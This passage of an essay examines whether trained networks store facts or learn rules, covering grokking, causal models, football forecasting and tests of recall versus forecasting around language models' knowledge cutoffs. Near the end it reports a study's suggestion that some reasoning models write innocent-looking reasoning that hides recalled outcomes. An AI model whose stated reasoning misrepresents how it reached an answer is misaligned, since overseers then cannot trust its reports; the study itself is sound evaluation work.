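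Small networks trained on about a thousand tasks or fewer came closest to ridge regression partway through training, then moved away from it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) calls this transience. With enough training, a network shifts from a predictor that generalizes to one that depends on the tasks it has seen. In modular arithmetic, networks depended on the cases they had seen first and generalized later.

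The 2025 paper explains such shifts as a trade between loss and complexity. In a simplified form, suppose that storing a task takes b bits, that the general method takes K bits, and that stored tasks save s bits of loss per training sequence. After T sequences, storage has the lower total if

T·s > M·b − K

Early in training, T is small, which favors the general method. Later, the accumulated savings can be large enough to justify storage. Having more tasks delays the switch to storing them because they take up more space and because the two predictors become more alike, which makes s smaller.

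In modular arithmetic, a network that knows the rule gains nothing from also storing the answers, so s is zero. Above the critical dataset size, the inequality therefore favors the rule from the start. Networks still stored the answers first because they learned them faster than the rule, so the inequality alone doesn't determine which they learn first. Varma and colleagues say they don't know why networks learn the rule more slowly.

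### A rule with random exceptions

Two theories from 2026 deal with networks that need both a rule and separate facts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, assume that every training case x is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1:

- with probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of w·x, where w is a hidden list of weights
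- with probability ε, the label is random

The network gets no indication of which labels are random. The model has two scores: the share of random labels the network recalls wrongly and the share of new cases on which it gets the rule wrong.

Half the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so the training data look exactly like data in which the rule's answer has been reversed with probability ε/2. This describes upsets well. If the stronger team wins 80 percent of matches that have a winner, then ε is 0.4, as if strength settled 60 percent of those matches and a coin toss settled the rest.

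Training minimizes

Σ loss(label, prediction) + (λ/2)·(a measure of the size of the parameters)

where λ is the strength of regularization, a general term for penalties such as weight decay. Farné and colleagues solve the model for learners whose internal features stay fixed during training. A simple linear learner can't do well on both scores at any value of λ. If it learns the rule it gets many exceptions wrong, and if it stores the exceptions it distorts the rule.

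Learners with many nonlinear features can do better. Two quantities determine their performance. One, μ₁, measures how strongly the features respond to linear patterns such as the rule. The other, μ⋆, measures the nonlinear response, which the learner can use for storage. With squared error as the loss, the value of λ that gives the best performance on the rule is

λ = μ₁² · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

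or as close to zero as possible if the formula gives a negative number. When the two terms are equal, the learner recalls every random label and also learns the rule as well as any learner of this type can. If μ⋆ is smaller, the best performance on the rule requires some regularization, which causes the learner to forget exceptions. If μ⋆ is larger, it recalls them all but learns the rule less well.

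The balance depends on how noisy the labels are. The two terms are equal when μ⋆² is 0.94 times μ₁² for ε = 0.1, and 3.4 times μ₁² for ε = 0.4, as in the football example. A learner suited to a nearly exact rule will therefore need regularization to learn a noisy one well, and the regularization will reduce its recall of upsets.

Storing all the exceptions doesn't make these learners improve more slowly with more data. For squared error, a hundred times as many cases always cuts the error on the rule about tenfold. The best possible method, which uses full knowledge of how the data arise, would cut it about a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could improve that fast while remembering the exceptions.

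They also tried real images and let the networks learn their own features. Cats had one label, dogs had the other, and 1,228 pictures of cars had random labels. After training a four-layer network without weight decay, they froze its features and refitted the final layer with different amounts of regularization. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its random label. But cars look different from cats and dogs, so the network could use appearance to separate the pictures it had to memorize from the rest. A football match that ends in an upset looks like any other beforehand, so football would be a harder test.

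### Rules and facts on one budget

Xu and colleagues write their division of stored information into rules, separate facts and a record of the training examples as an equation:

I(W;S) = I(W;R) + I(W;F|R) + I(W;T|Z)

where I is the information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. W is the trained network, S its training set, R the rules and F the atomic facts, meaning those that no rule supplies. Z is the complete set of true facts, and T records which of them were in the training set. A vertical bar means "given". They call the last term excess memorization.

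For match results, the rules would be the process model, and the atomic facts would be whatever that model leaves uncertain. A network that stored everything would use K bits for the rules and N·h1 bits for the atomic facts, the same as a process model and table together. Excess memorization would include knowing that one newspaper's report was in the training data and another's was not, which doesn't help with recall or forecasting.

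If the network can hold at most C bits, and it accepts every true atomic fact, then the share of false ones that it also accepts is at least

2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

Here n₁ is the number of atomic facts, C_rule is the least information needed to recover the rules to a given accuracy, and C_gen is the least excess memorization consistent with the gap between training and held-out loss. The result assumes that true facts are rare among the plausible ones and that the rules are independent of the atomic facts. Each bit per fact used for rules or excess memorization doubles this minimum.

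In their comparison of networks trained with 16, 256 and 6,400 rules, every network had 24,704 atomic facts to store. With 8,192 relations in the vocabulary, naming the result of a rule takes at most 13 bits, so 16 rules need at most 208 bits and 6,400 need at most about 83,000. The difference is 3.4 bits per atomic fact, enough to raise the minimum about tenfold for the same C. They found more false facts with more rules, as expected, but that result doesn't test the tenfold estimate.

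In another set of experiments, with 1,024 rules and 3,520 atomic facts, the larger networks accepted few false facts and were almost always right about derived facts that were not in their training data. Competition between rules and facts therefore matters mainly when a network has limited capacity.

### When outcomes are noisy

The rules in these relations are exact, so a derived fact never needs separate storage. A football forecast still leaves part of each result to store, and by the earlier condition it repays its cost when

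N > K / (h0 − h1)

For addition modulo 113, the rule saves 6.8 bits per case. Predicting matches as well as a bookmaker does saves about 0.16 bits per match. If a forecasting rule took up as much of a network's capacity as modular addition, it would need about 43 times as many cases to be worth learning, or 64,000 matches compared with 1,500 additions.

Stored results also remain useful after a network has learned to forecast, because they remove uncertainty that no forecast can. In this respect, match reports are more like the regression tasks than modular arithmetic. If a result appears in many reports, a network might forecast it at first and recall it later.

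A model must also give each team an accurate probability of winning. Farné and colleagues count an answer as right or wrong, but log loss also penalizes overconfidence. If the stronger team wins 80 percent of the time, a model that always gives it a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8 picks the same winners, but its average loss rises from 0.72 to 1.34 bits.

Memorization could produce this kind of overconfidence. If a network has stored every upset in its training data, its general rule can grow more confident in strong teams without raising the training loss, because the stored results correct the forecasts for those matches. The overconfidence would raise the loss only on matches whose results the network had not yet stored. Training that keeps introducing new matches therefore encourages sensible probabilities, while many passes over the same matches may not.

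### Does gradient descent prefer short descriptions?

Gradient descent lowers only the log loss, so it isn't obvious why a network that can store every result would also learn a rule. The experiments support part of this objection.

Most of the networks that learned a rule despite having room for a table had some additional pressure toward simplicity. In the arithmetic experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also link delayed generalization to the overall size of the parameters. They produced it with images, language and molecules and eliminated it in arithmetic, so the long delay is not inherent to either kind of task. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalization in linear regression and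 other methods that use no neural network. They suggest that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

Weight decay can't be the only cause of generalization, though, because the division network that generalized after nearly a million steps was trained without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has a weaker effect in the same direction. Adding noise to training also helped networks generalize on arithmetic.

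The strength of weight decay made no difference to the critical dataset size in modular addition, but it clearly changed the threshold in the regression tasks. This may be because a rule for addition fits the training data as well as stored answers do, so even slight weight decay can make the network favor the rule. In the regression tasks, storage fits the training data better, so weight decay has to be strong enough to outweigh that advantage. Storage also fits repeated match results better, so the strength of weight decay would probably affect how far a network with spare capacity relies on recall.

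None of these pressures measures description length. The clearest evidence comes from networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. With 95 percent of the table in training, they stored about 59,000 bits of answers, although a formula of only a few symbols produces them. A learner that minimized description length would have chosen the formula. Training seems to favor rules that a network can carry out with small parameters and reach by gradual adjustment, and some short rules don't meet both conditions.

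### From arithmetic to match reports

A network learning modular division trains on each example far more often than a language model does. Power and colleagues used batches of 512 equations, so their network had trained on each of its 4,656 examples about 110 times by the time it memorized them, and about 110,000 times by a million steps. If a third-division match has three reports in a language model's training data, the model encounters it far fewer than 110 times. Long delays between memorizing and generalizing are therefore unlikely for obscure results, because the model may never memorize them.

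The loss for the arithmetic networks also covered only the answers, so they didn't need parameters for predicting other text. A network trained on match reports has to fit a forecasting rule and the rest of the text into the same parameters. The web-text experiments have this constraint too, but their results don't include how well the networks predicted outcomes.

We should also expect a less sudden change in football than in modular arithmetic. According to Varma and colleagues, the sharp switch in modular arithmetic depends on there being nothing between a table and the complete rule. Football has many partial rules. Home advantage helps a little, league position helps more, and injuries and recent form help further. Each rule requires a different amount of capacity and saves a different number of bits, so a network could learn them one by one as its capacity and training data grow.

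In arithmetic and regression, the input contains everything the rule needs. A match report may give the names of two teams but not how good they are, and a network can then make a forecast only if it has stored something about them. The derived facts that Xu and colleagues used are more like the match report, since a rule for finding someone's grandmother is useless without stored facts about parents. Similarly, a network that stores more about teams may forecast better even if it learns no new rules.

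## Whether compression favors causal models or only statistical ones

A network that has stored team strengths and learned a forecasting rule has a process model. It can predict most matches well and still be wrong about what would happen if an outside event, such as an injury to a player or a ban on spectators, changed part of the process. A causal model is a process model that stays accurate under such changes. Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind the text would be much more significant if that understanding were causal.

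### Three predictors of a match

The base rate gives every home team the same 46 percent chance of winning, and a team rating such as Elo adjusts that chance for each side's strength. A goals model looks at the things that produce goals, such as who plays in attack, who defends and whether a home crowd is present, and estimates how many each side will score.

Suppose a goals model predicts 1.8 goals for the home team and 1.2 for the visitors. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, then gives the home team a 51 percent chance of winning. A good rating might give the same figure. On the morning of the match, the home team's leading scorer is injured. The goals model lowers the team's expected goals to 1.4, which reduces its chance of winning to 42 percent. The rating still gives 51 percent because it comes from matches in which he played, and the base rate stays at 46 percent.

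The rating could take line-ups into account by comparing the team's results with and without the striker, but this comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose the manager rests him for easy matches. The team wins 50 percent of the hard matches he plays in and 75 percent of the easy ones he misses, though it would have won 85 percent of those with him. The records then show the team winning more often without him. A forecaster who relies on this pattern will do well as long as the manager keeps choosing line-ups the same way. If the striker breaks his leg before a hard match, the same forecaster will rate the team's chances higher, although they have fallen.

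Log loss penalizes such mistakes very lightly. If the goals model is right about the injured striker, a forecaster who keeps the old probabilities loses an average of 0.03 bits on that match. If one match in ten has such an injury, the average loss over all matches is 0.003 bits.

### Football without crowds

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic stopped football for a few months, and many leagues then finished their seasons in empty stadiums. *Home advantage of European major football leagues under COVID-19 pandemic* (Konaka, 2021) compares these matches with normal ones. The matches in empty stadiums covered only part of a season, so the home teams could have been weaker or stronger than usual. Konaka corrected for this uneven schedule with a method that compares pairs of teams. Home advantage generally fell, but the size of the change varied between leagues. It became negative in Germany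 and showed no statistically significant change in England.

The base rate fails here because it assumes that the next match is played under the same conditions as earlier ones. A rating system has the same problem because it adds a fixed bonus for the home side, but its estimates of the teams' strength remain useful. A goals model also fails if it uses a single number for home advantage. It needs a separate number for the effect of the crowd, but there was little data to estimate this before 2020 because nearly every match had spectators.

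The failure is obvious to a football fan but adds only a few bits to the loss. If home and away wins each become 37.5 percent likely, a forecaster who still gives them 46 and 29 percent loses about 0.03 extra bits per match. Germany's first division played its last nine rounds without crowds, roughly 80 matches, so the total extra loss would be between 2 and 3 bits.

A forecaster who concluded that home advantage comes from the crowd would have made wrong predictions a few months later. Schank, Voigt and Orthey (2024), in *During and after COVID-19*, confirm that home advantage disappeared in those nine German rounds, almost entirely because home teams scored fewer goals. But in the 2020–21 season, when most matches were still played without spectators, home advantage was very close to its 2018–19 level. They conclude that the teams had got used to empty stadiums.

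Chance could also explain part of the change. With 80 matches, the gap between the shares of home and away wins has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a fall from 17 points to zero is less than two standard errors. Other things also changed in May 2020. The players were returning from a long break, and the leagues could allow five substitutes per team instead of three.

Argentina's matches help separate the effect of visiting fans from that of home fans, because the country banned visiting fans for more than ten years and then, during the pandemic, played many matches with no fans at all. Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé (2023), in *Visitors Out!*, analyzed more than 20 years of these matches and found that the ban on visiting fans helped the top five teams during its first two years. With no fans at all, most teams did worse at home than away. No single number for the crowd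 effect can account for the results from Argentina, England and both German seasons, as a causal model would have to.

### The argument from independent mechanisms

Despite these small savings, there is a general argument that compression should lead to causal models. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, measure descriptions by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing described. They represent causes by a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Applied to a learner, the reasoning goes like this:

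1. A separate mechanism produces each variable from its direct causes.
2. The mechanisms are independent, meaning that knowing one of them doesn't help to describe another in fewer bits.
3. The shortest description of all the probabilities together therefore consists of the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another.
4. A description that follows the wrong arrows can't be shorter, and is often longer because its parts repeat the same information.
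5. A learner that looks for the shortest description will therefore tend to find the causal structure.

In symbols, the third step is

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ))

up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf propose rejecting any causal diagram that breaks this equation.

One of their examples translates into football. A team plays half its matches at home. At each venue, the distance its players run has a bell-shaped distribution with a spread of σ, and the average is μ + λ at home and μ − λ away. Describing the distribution of venues first takes almost no information, because home and away are equally likely. Describing the distribution of distance given the venue then takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ.

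The reverse model treats distance as the cause of venue. It first describes the distribution of all distances, which has two humps if λ is large enough and takes all three numbers to describe. It then describes the probability of a home match given the distance, which is an S-shaped curve centered at μ with a steepness that depends on λ/σ². This curve takes two more numbers, but both can be calculated from the first three. If distance determined the venue, this agreement would be a strange coincidence, since with a slightly steeper S-curve the distances for each venue would no longer form a bell curve.

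The same theory explains why the goals model could handle the injured striker. According to *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025), once we know a variable's direct causes and its mechanism, knowing the other mechanisms or earlier causes doesn't let us compress the variable any further. If we know both line-ups and how line-ups produce goals, learning whether the absent striker is injured or being rested doesn't help us compress the goals.

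### Why the shortest description may not be causal

The second step makes a strong assumption, that the mechanisms are independent. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) defines two mechanisms as independent when their shortest joint description is no shorter than their separate descriptions added together. Janzing and Schölkopf treat independence as a first principle, and acknowledge that deriving it from their causal principle would be circular. Independence is plausible for planets, but in football people design many of the mechanisms in response to one another. A club buys fast defenders because its rivals have fast strikers, so a description of one team helps to describe the others.

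Different causal structures can fit the same data. Take two yes-or-no facts, whether the striker plays and whether the team wins. A description that starts with the striker uses three numbers, which are how often he plays and how often the team wins with and without him. One that starts with the result also uses three, which are how often the team wins and how often he plays in the matches it wins and in those it doesn't. Both give every combination the same probability, so counting numbers doesn't favor either. A third factor, such as the difficulty of the match, could produce the same pattern without the striker having any effect.

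Janzing and Schölkopf prove that with two variables, describing the parts separately in the wrong causal direction takes at most twice as many bits as in the right one, apart from a constant. If the right description takes 60 bits, finding it saves at most about 60 bits. Both descriptions give the same log loss because they assign the same probabilities, so the only saving is in the length of the model's description, which gradient descent doesn't take into account.

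A clever compressor may not even make that saving. In the running example, it could store μ, λ and σ once and compute both curves from them. It would then have the shortest possible description of the data, but that description would not show whether moving the match changes the distance or running further moves the match. Step 5 is therefore the weakest part of the argument as applied to learners. The shortest description is enough to predict either variable from the other, but it need not represent what happens when someone intervenes.

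Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses minimum description length as a practical substitute when choosing between two causal directions. Janzing and Schölkopf mention a case in which predicting an effect from its cause is easy but predicting the cause from the effect is computationally intractable. In such a case, a network limited to a few computational steps might model the causal direction. But it has to predict text in the order it was written, and match reports often put the result before its causes.

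Finally, causal detail can take more bits to store than it saves. In the collection of 90,014 matches with bookmakers' odds, knowing the effect of injuries might save 0.03 bits in one match out of ten, or about 270 bits in total. Storing a 3-bit rating for one important player per team each season would take about 14,000 bits, so by the earlier break-even conditions, a network shouldn't store those ratings for this purpose. A general rule that losing the leading scorer cuts expected goals by about a fifth might take only 20 bits, which would be worthwhile if reports mentioned the absence before the result.

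### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Planets are a much better case for the argument than football, because the law governing their motion is short and chance plays almost no part. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions as tokens, using 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

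Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had found Newtonian mechanics. They reasoned that a learner's assumptions show in how it generalizes from very little data. They made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the true state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and trained a separate copy of the network further on each. If the network relied on the true state, the copies should have given similar answers for planets in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

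They also trained the network further to predict gravitational force, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then used a program to find the formula that best matched the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out distance. The program did find Newton's law in all five samples when it used the output of a simple predictor that received the true state.

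A search for formulas can fit noise, so the formulas call for some caution. But the predicted forces were also plainly wrong when Vafa and colleagues compared them with the true ones. Repeating the experiment with only two bodies of similar mass in each system did not help.

A smaller test used three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although the models had surely trained on many statements of Newton's law. Evidently, a model that has memorized a law won't necessarily apply it to unlabeled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

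The network had little need to learn gravity to predict its training data. The simulation left out the pull of one planet on another, so every planet stayed on a fixed ellipse. Johannes Kepler described such orbits in the 17th century without any theory of force. A network can predict all of a planet's later positions by fitting an ellipse to the earlier ones. It would need masses and forces only if something disturbed the orbit.

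Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that networks do this in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first identified a problem with the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbors. Its internal map of space was still poor after training. Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary numbers for the positions. They also added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

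They then varied how many past positions the network could use. To find out what it represented, they scored how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal activity, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network represented forces, as Newton's theory does, when it was given two positions, and the ellipse when it was given a hundred. Its predictions were more accurate with a hundred, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise, so the less causal model had the lower loss. The force appeared clearly only after the researchers removed the information the network needed to fit an ellipse.

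If a passing star pushed the planet into a new orbit, a network that computes forces could predict that orbit from the first two positions after the push, whereas one that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs a mechanism like Newton's to make predictions in conditions very different from its training data. Two positions are enough in their data because every solar system had the same sun, but they would not determine the force if the sun's mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data.

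Vafa and colleagues found another kind of shortcut in Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. The network had kept the parts of the board that mattered for predicting the next move.

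Still, a partial model of the board can be very useful. After further training, the transformer pretrained on those games correctly identified which color had more pieces on the board 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch.

### Finding a hidden cause in scattered records

Language models can do better when one hidden fact explains many records. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on records that each contained only a small clue. In one experiment, the records gave distances between well-known cities and a hidden city with a label such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and no record named the hidden city.

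GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 distance records for each of five cities identified only by labels. It then named the city behind a label correctly 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning or having the records in its prompt. We would expect this if training favors short descriptions, because a latitude and longitude can replace thousands of distances. The model also already had a map of the world from its earlier training, so it only needed to connect each new label to a place on that map.

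Another experiment used data more like match results, individual tosses of biased coins. The model had to tell whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. A single toss can't reveal this, and Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish the two with 90 percent confidence. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80 percent coin gave that answer a higher probability than models trained on the 70 percent coin did. The researchers used these probabilities to identify which coin each model was trained on, and were right for 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4. The models had combined many random outcomes into an estimate of the process behind them, much as a team rating combines match results.

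The method was unreliable with more complex patterns. When each group of examples came from one of two unnamed mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 identified the pair better than chance but did poorly overall. In all five tasks, it did worse when given up to 200 of the records in the prompt than when trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models inferred the hidden facts during training instead of recalling the records and working out the answer when asked.

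A coin's bias causes its results, but none of the tests changed a coin. A model that has inferred a bias of 0.8 might not be able to predict what would happen if someone bent the coin. The experiments support the claim that training can find a short hidden explanation, especially when the model already has most of the necessary parts, but they don't show that the model will learn how an intervention would change that explanation.

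### When good performance requires a causal model

Changing conditions can favor causal models where compression alone does not. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough set of changes. The model is more accurate when the decisions are better, and an agent that always makes the best possible decision must have learned the true model.

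A bettor's choices illustrate how the proof works. Suppose that with a crowd, home teams win 61 percent of the matches that have a winner. The bettor can back either side at even odds, and a draw returns the stake. The authorities will close the stadium with probability q, and the bettor is willing to back the home team until q reaches 0.69. At that point, both bets must be equally good:

0.61 × 0.31 + p × 0.69 = 0.5

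where p is the home team's chance without a crowd. This gives p ≈ 0.45. The bettor never stated that number, but anyone could work it out from the bets. By combining many different changes in this way, Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal diagram and its probabilities.

The result holds only if the agent learns what has changed and the changes cover all the variables that matter to its decisions, including mixtures of changes like the one above. The changes must also affect which decision is best. The main result also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the variables it is trying to predict, as with a small bet on a football match. The theorem doesn't imply that a network with low average loss on ordinary text has a causal model, because such a network may do badly under conditions that the text rarely covers.

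Many changes do appear in text, such as injuries to players, managers' resignations, and clubs' moves to new stadiums. In 1992 football banned goalkeepers from picking up balls deliberately kicked to them by teammates, and it later introduced video referees. Match reports often mention such changes, which meets the requirement that the learner be told about them. In Germany, stadiums were only partly full for much of the 2021–22 season, and Schank and colleagues found that home advantage depended on how full they were. This is more informative than a comparison of full and empty stadiums.

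But in football, several things change at once. Injuries are more common when a team is tired, and an old team has both more injuries and slower players. A rule change applies to every match after a certain date, as does everything else that was new that season. Many combinations of these factors never occur. A network could also store an exception for 2020, as it might for Saudi Arabia's upset, without connecting it to crowds. It would then predict the known results correctly, but its predictions for the next ban on spectators would be no better.

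Changes like these probably push a network toward some causal knowledge, particularly about things that vary often and independently, such as line-ups. But a collection of match reports can't come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

### Causal statements in the text

A language model also trains on text that states causal facts outright. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that this explains any apparent success at causal reasoning. They start from the structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They then define a "meta" version whose variables are causal facts about other such models. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained correlations between such facts.

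For example, a network trained on text that often puts "home advantage" near "the crowd" and "spurs them on" could generate the claim that crowds help the home team without being able to predict how an empty stadium would affect results. Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models recite causal knowledge and are not causal themselves. Their experiments suggested that the models of the time were weak even at reciting it.

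Causal statements in text are also data about causes. A reporter who writes that a team struggled because its goalkeeper was injured gives information that a list of scores lacks. Physicians who describe a drug trial report the results of a deliberate intervention. Statements like these can help a learner choose between causal structures that fit all the observed outcomes equally well. A general statement such as "teams score less without their best striker" also takes few bits to store, and thousands of texts repeat it in some form.

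Writers can be mistaken about causes. A network that had learned from commentators that home advantage comes entirely from the crowd would have been wrong about Germany's 2020–21 season. But people also learn most of what they know about causes from others, and we don't usually say that a doctor who learned about a drug from a textbook lacks causal knowledge.

The test is whether the network can apply such a statement to a new case. Many articles discuss how Argentina would play without Messi, so a network could answer that question by repeating them. Probably no one has written about how a particular third-division team would do without its left back. To forecast a match that he misses, the network would have to combine a general statement about missing defenders with information about the team. If its forecasts for such cases were consistently good, it would have a causal model of that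 part of football, even if it had learned the whole model from other people's explanations.

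## Testing whether a trained model recalls or forecasts

Good forecasts of new matches would be evidence that a network has a process model, causal or not. Such forecasts are hard to collect because a large model's training data already include the results of most matches anyone could ask about.

### Splitting the data by event or by date

Log loss on randomly held-out documents is a weak test of forecasting, because the training data still contain other reports of the same events. If developers hold back one document in a hundred, about 100 of 10,000 reports of the 2022 World Cup final go into the test set and 9,900 stay in the training data. Even for an obscure match with three reports, if one is in the test set, the chance that the other two are also there is only one in 10,000. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the same problem in finance,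 where a model trains on a company's announcement together with later articles about how the share price reacted.

A fair test has to hold back whole events, which means removing from the training data every text that reveals their outcomes, including league tables and reports of the next round. Even if developers managed this, the model would still train on text about what the teams did afterwards. Its forecast of Argentina's match against Saudi Arabia in November 2022 could draw on how well Argentina played in December, which no forecaster knew at the time.

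A date split means training a model only on text written before a certain day and testing it on events after that day. If the dates are right, developers don't have to search for leaks, because nothing written before a final can reveal who won. But owners update their web pages, so a club's page dated 2021 may list a trophy won in 2022. A date split can also make a model's forecasting rules look worse than they are. A year after the split, players and managers have changed clubs, so even a model with good rules would be applying them to outdated squads.

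Most researchers can't retrain a large model for either kind of split, but every model's knowledge cutoff already gives them a rough split by date.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

The simplest test is to ask a model about events before and after its training cutoff and look for a drop in accuracy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found such a drop when they asked GPT-4o whether the S&P 500 rose or fell on given days. An unusually good score on past events can suggest recall even without this comparison. Bookmakers' odds leave more than one bit of uncertainty per football match, so a model whose log loss averages 0.1 bits on past matches must have recalled many of the results.

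Smaller drops are harder to interpret, because the later questions may be more difficult. The stated cutoff can also be misleading. Crane and colleagues found that recall of economic figures weakens during the last year before the cutoff, and developers may add newer text in later stages of training. Either would make the drop less sharp.

Suitable questions are also scarce. Each new model has a later cutoff, so some events that could test earlier models can't test it, and a fair comparison of several models needs events after the latest of their cutoffs. Researchers have therefore tried to reuse past events by telling the model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date.

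### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether such an instruction works. They put about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They describe about 200 of the questions as settled before every model's cutoff and about 275 as settled after every model's cutoff. In one condition they asked only for a probability. In another they told the model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date before any of the questions were settled. They asked each question three times per condition and averaged the results.

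They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

The models averaged 0.11 on past questions and a worse 0.24 on future ones. The paper reports these averages for models given the instruction, but they fit its other figures only if the models answered without it. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done as badly on past questions as on future ones. It closed 48 percent of the gap.

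The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes political outcomes harder to suppress. That would fit with models memorizing a fact only once it appears often enough in their training data, so a model may have stored little about an obscure business figure.

Reading the models' reasoning did not help find the leaks. When the researchers gave the instruction and also asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98 percent of the reasoning did not mention anything after the date, yet the gap remained. One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a rough starting point might be 10 to 20 percent, then answered 4 percent. The reasoning would look the same whether the model lowered the figure because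 it had memorized that the war went on or because 4 percent was a sensible estimate for that war.

Three of the nine models had been trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers. Their remaining gap was larger than the other six models' gap, at 0.086 compared with 0.064 for direct answers. Li and colleagues think this training teaches a model to write innocent-looking reasoning that leads to an answer it already has. That is possible, but both groups are small and contain very different models, and the three may simply have stored more outcomes.

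### Are the later questions just harder?

To check this, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for people.

The models also showed little ability to forecast. Their score of 0.24 on future questions is hardly better than they would get by answering 0.5 every time. If the answer to 30 percent of the questions were yes, someone who knew only that base rate could do better, scoring 0.21.

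The best evidence comes from two models with different cutoffs. GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is September 2024, while the paper lists DeepSeek-V3.2's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Questions settled in the last three months of 2024 were therefore settled after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's.

| Brier score | Late-2024 questions | Questions after both cutoffs |
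|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 on the late-2024 questions but slightly worse on later ones, so general skill can't explain its advantage. Question difficulty can't explain it either, because both models answered the same questions. In the quarterly results, each model's Brier score jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

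This comparison is close to the ideal experiment of training one network with an outcome and another without it, but it has two problems. The networks come from different developers and differ in much more than a few months of text. Those months also contain more than outcomes, so a model trained on the news of November 2024 may have stored that two sides were close to a deal but not whether they signed it. Some of the 0.068 difference could therefore come from better background knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that the comparison rules this out because both models faced the same questions at the same distance from their answers, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 had information from the decisive weeks.

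The division of the questions is also unclear. A clean division would have excluded questions from between the earliest and latest model cutoffs, but the paper includes some from late 2024 and doesn't give their number. One question whose answer supposedly couldn't be in Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025. That ceasefire began in November 2024, and the model's stated cutoff is January 2025. If other "future" questions were also resolved before some models' cutoffs, the effect of recall is probably larger than the study found.

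### Two routes to an answer

When the researchers gave no instruction about dates, step-by-step reasoning made the models' scores worse on past questions and better on future ones. With the instruction, it changed the scores little on either set.

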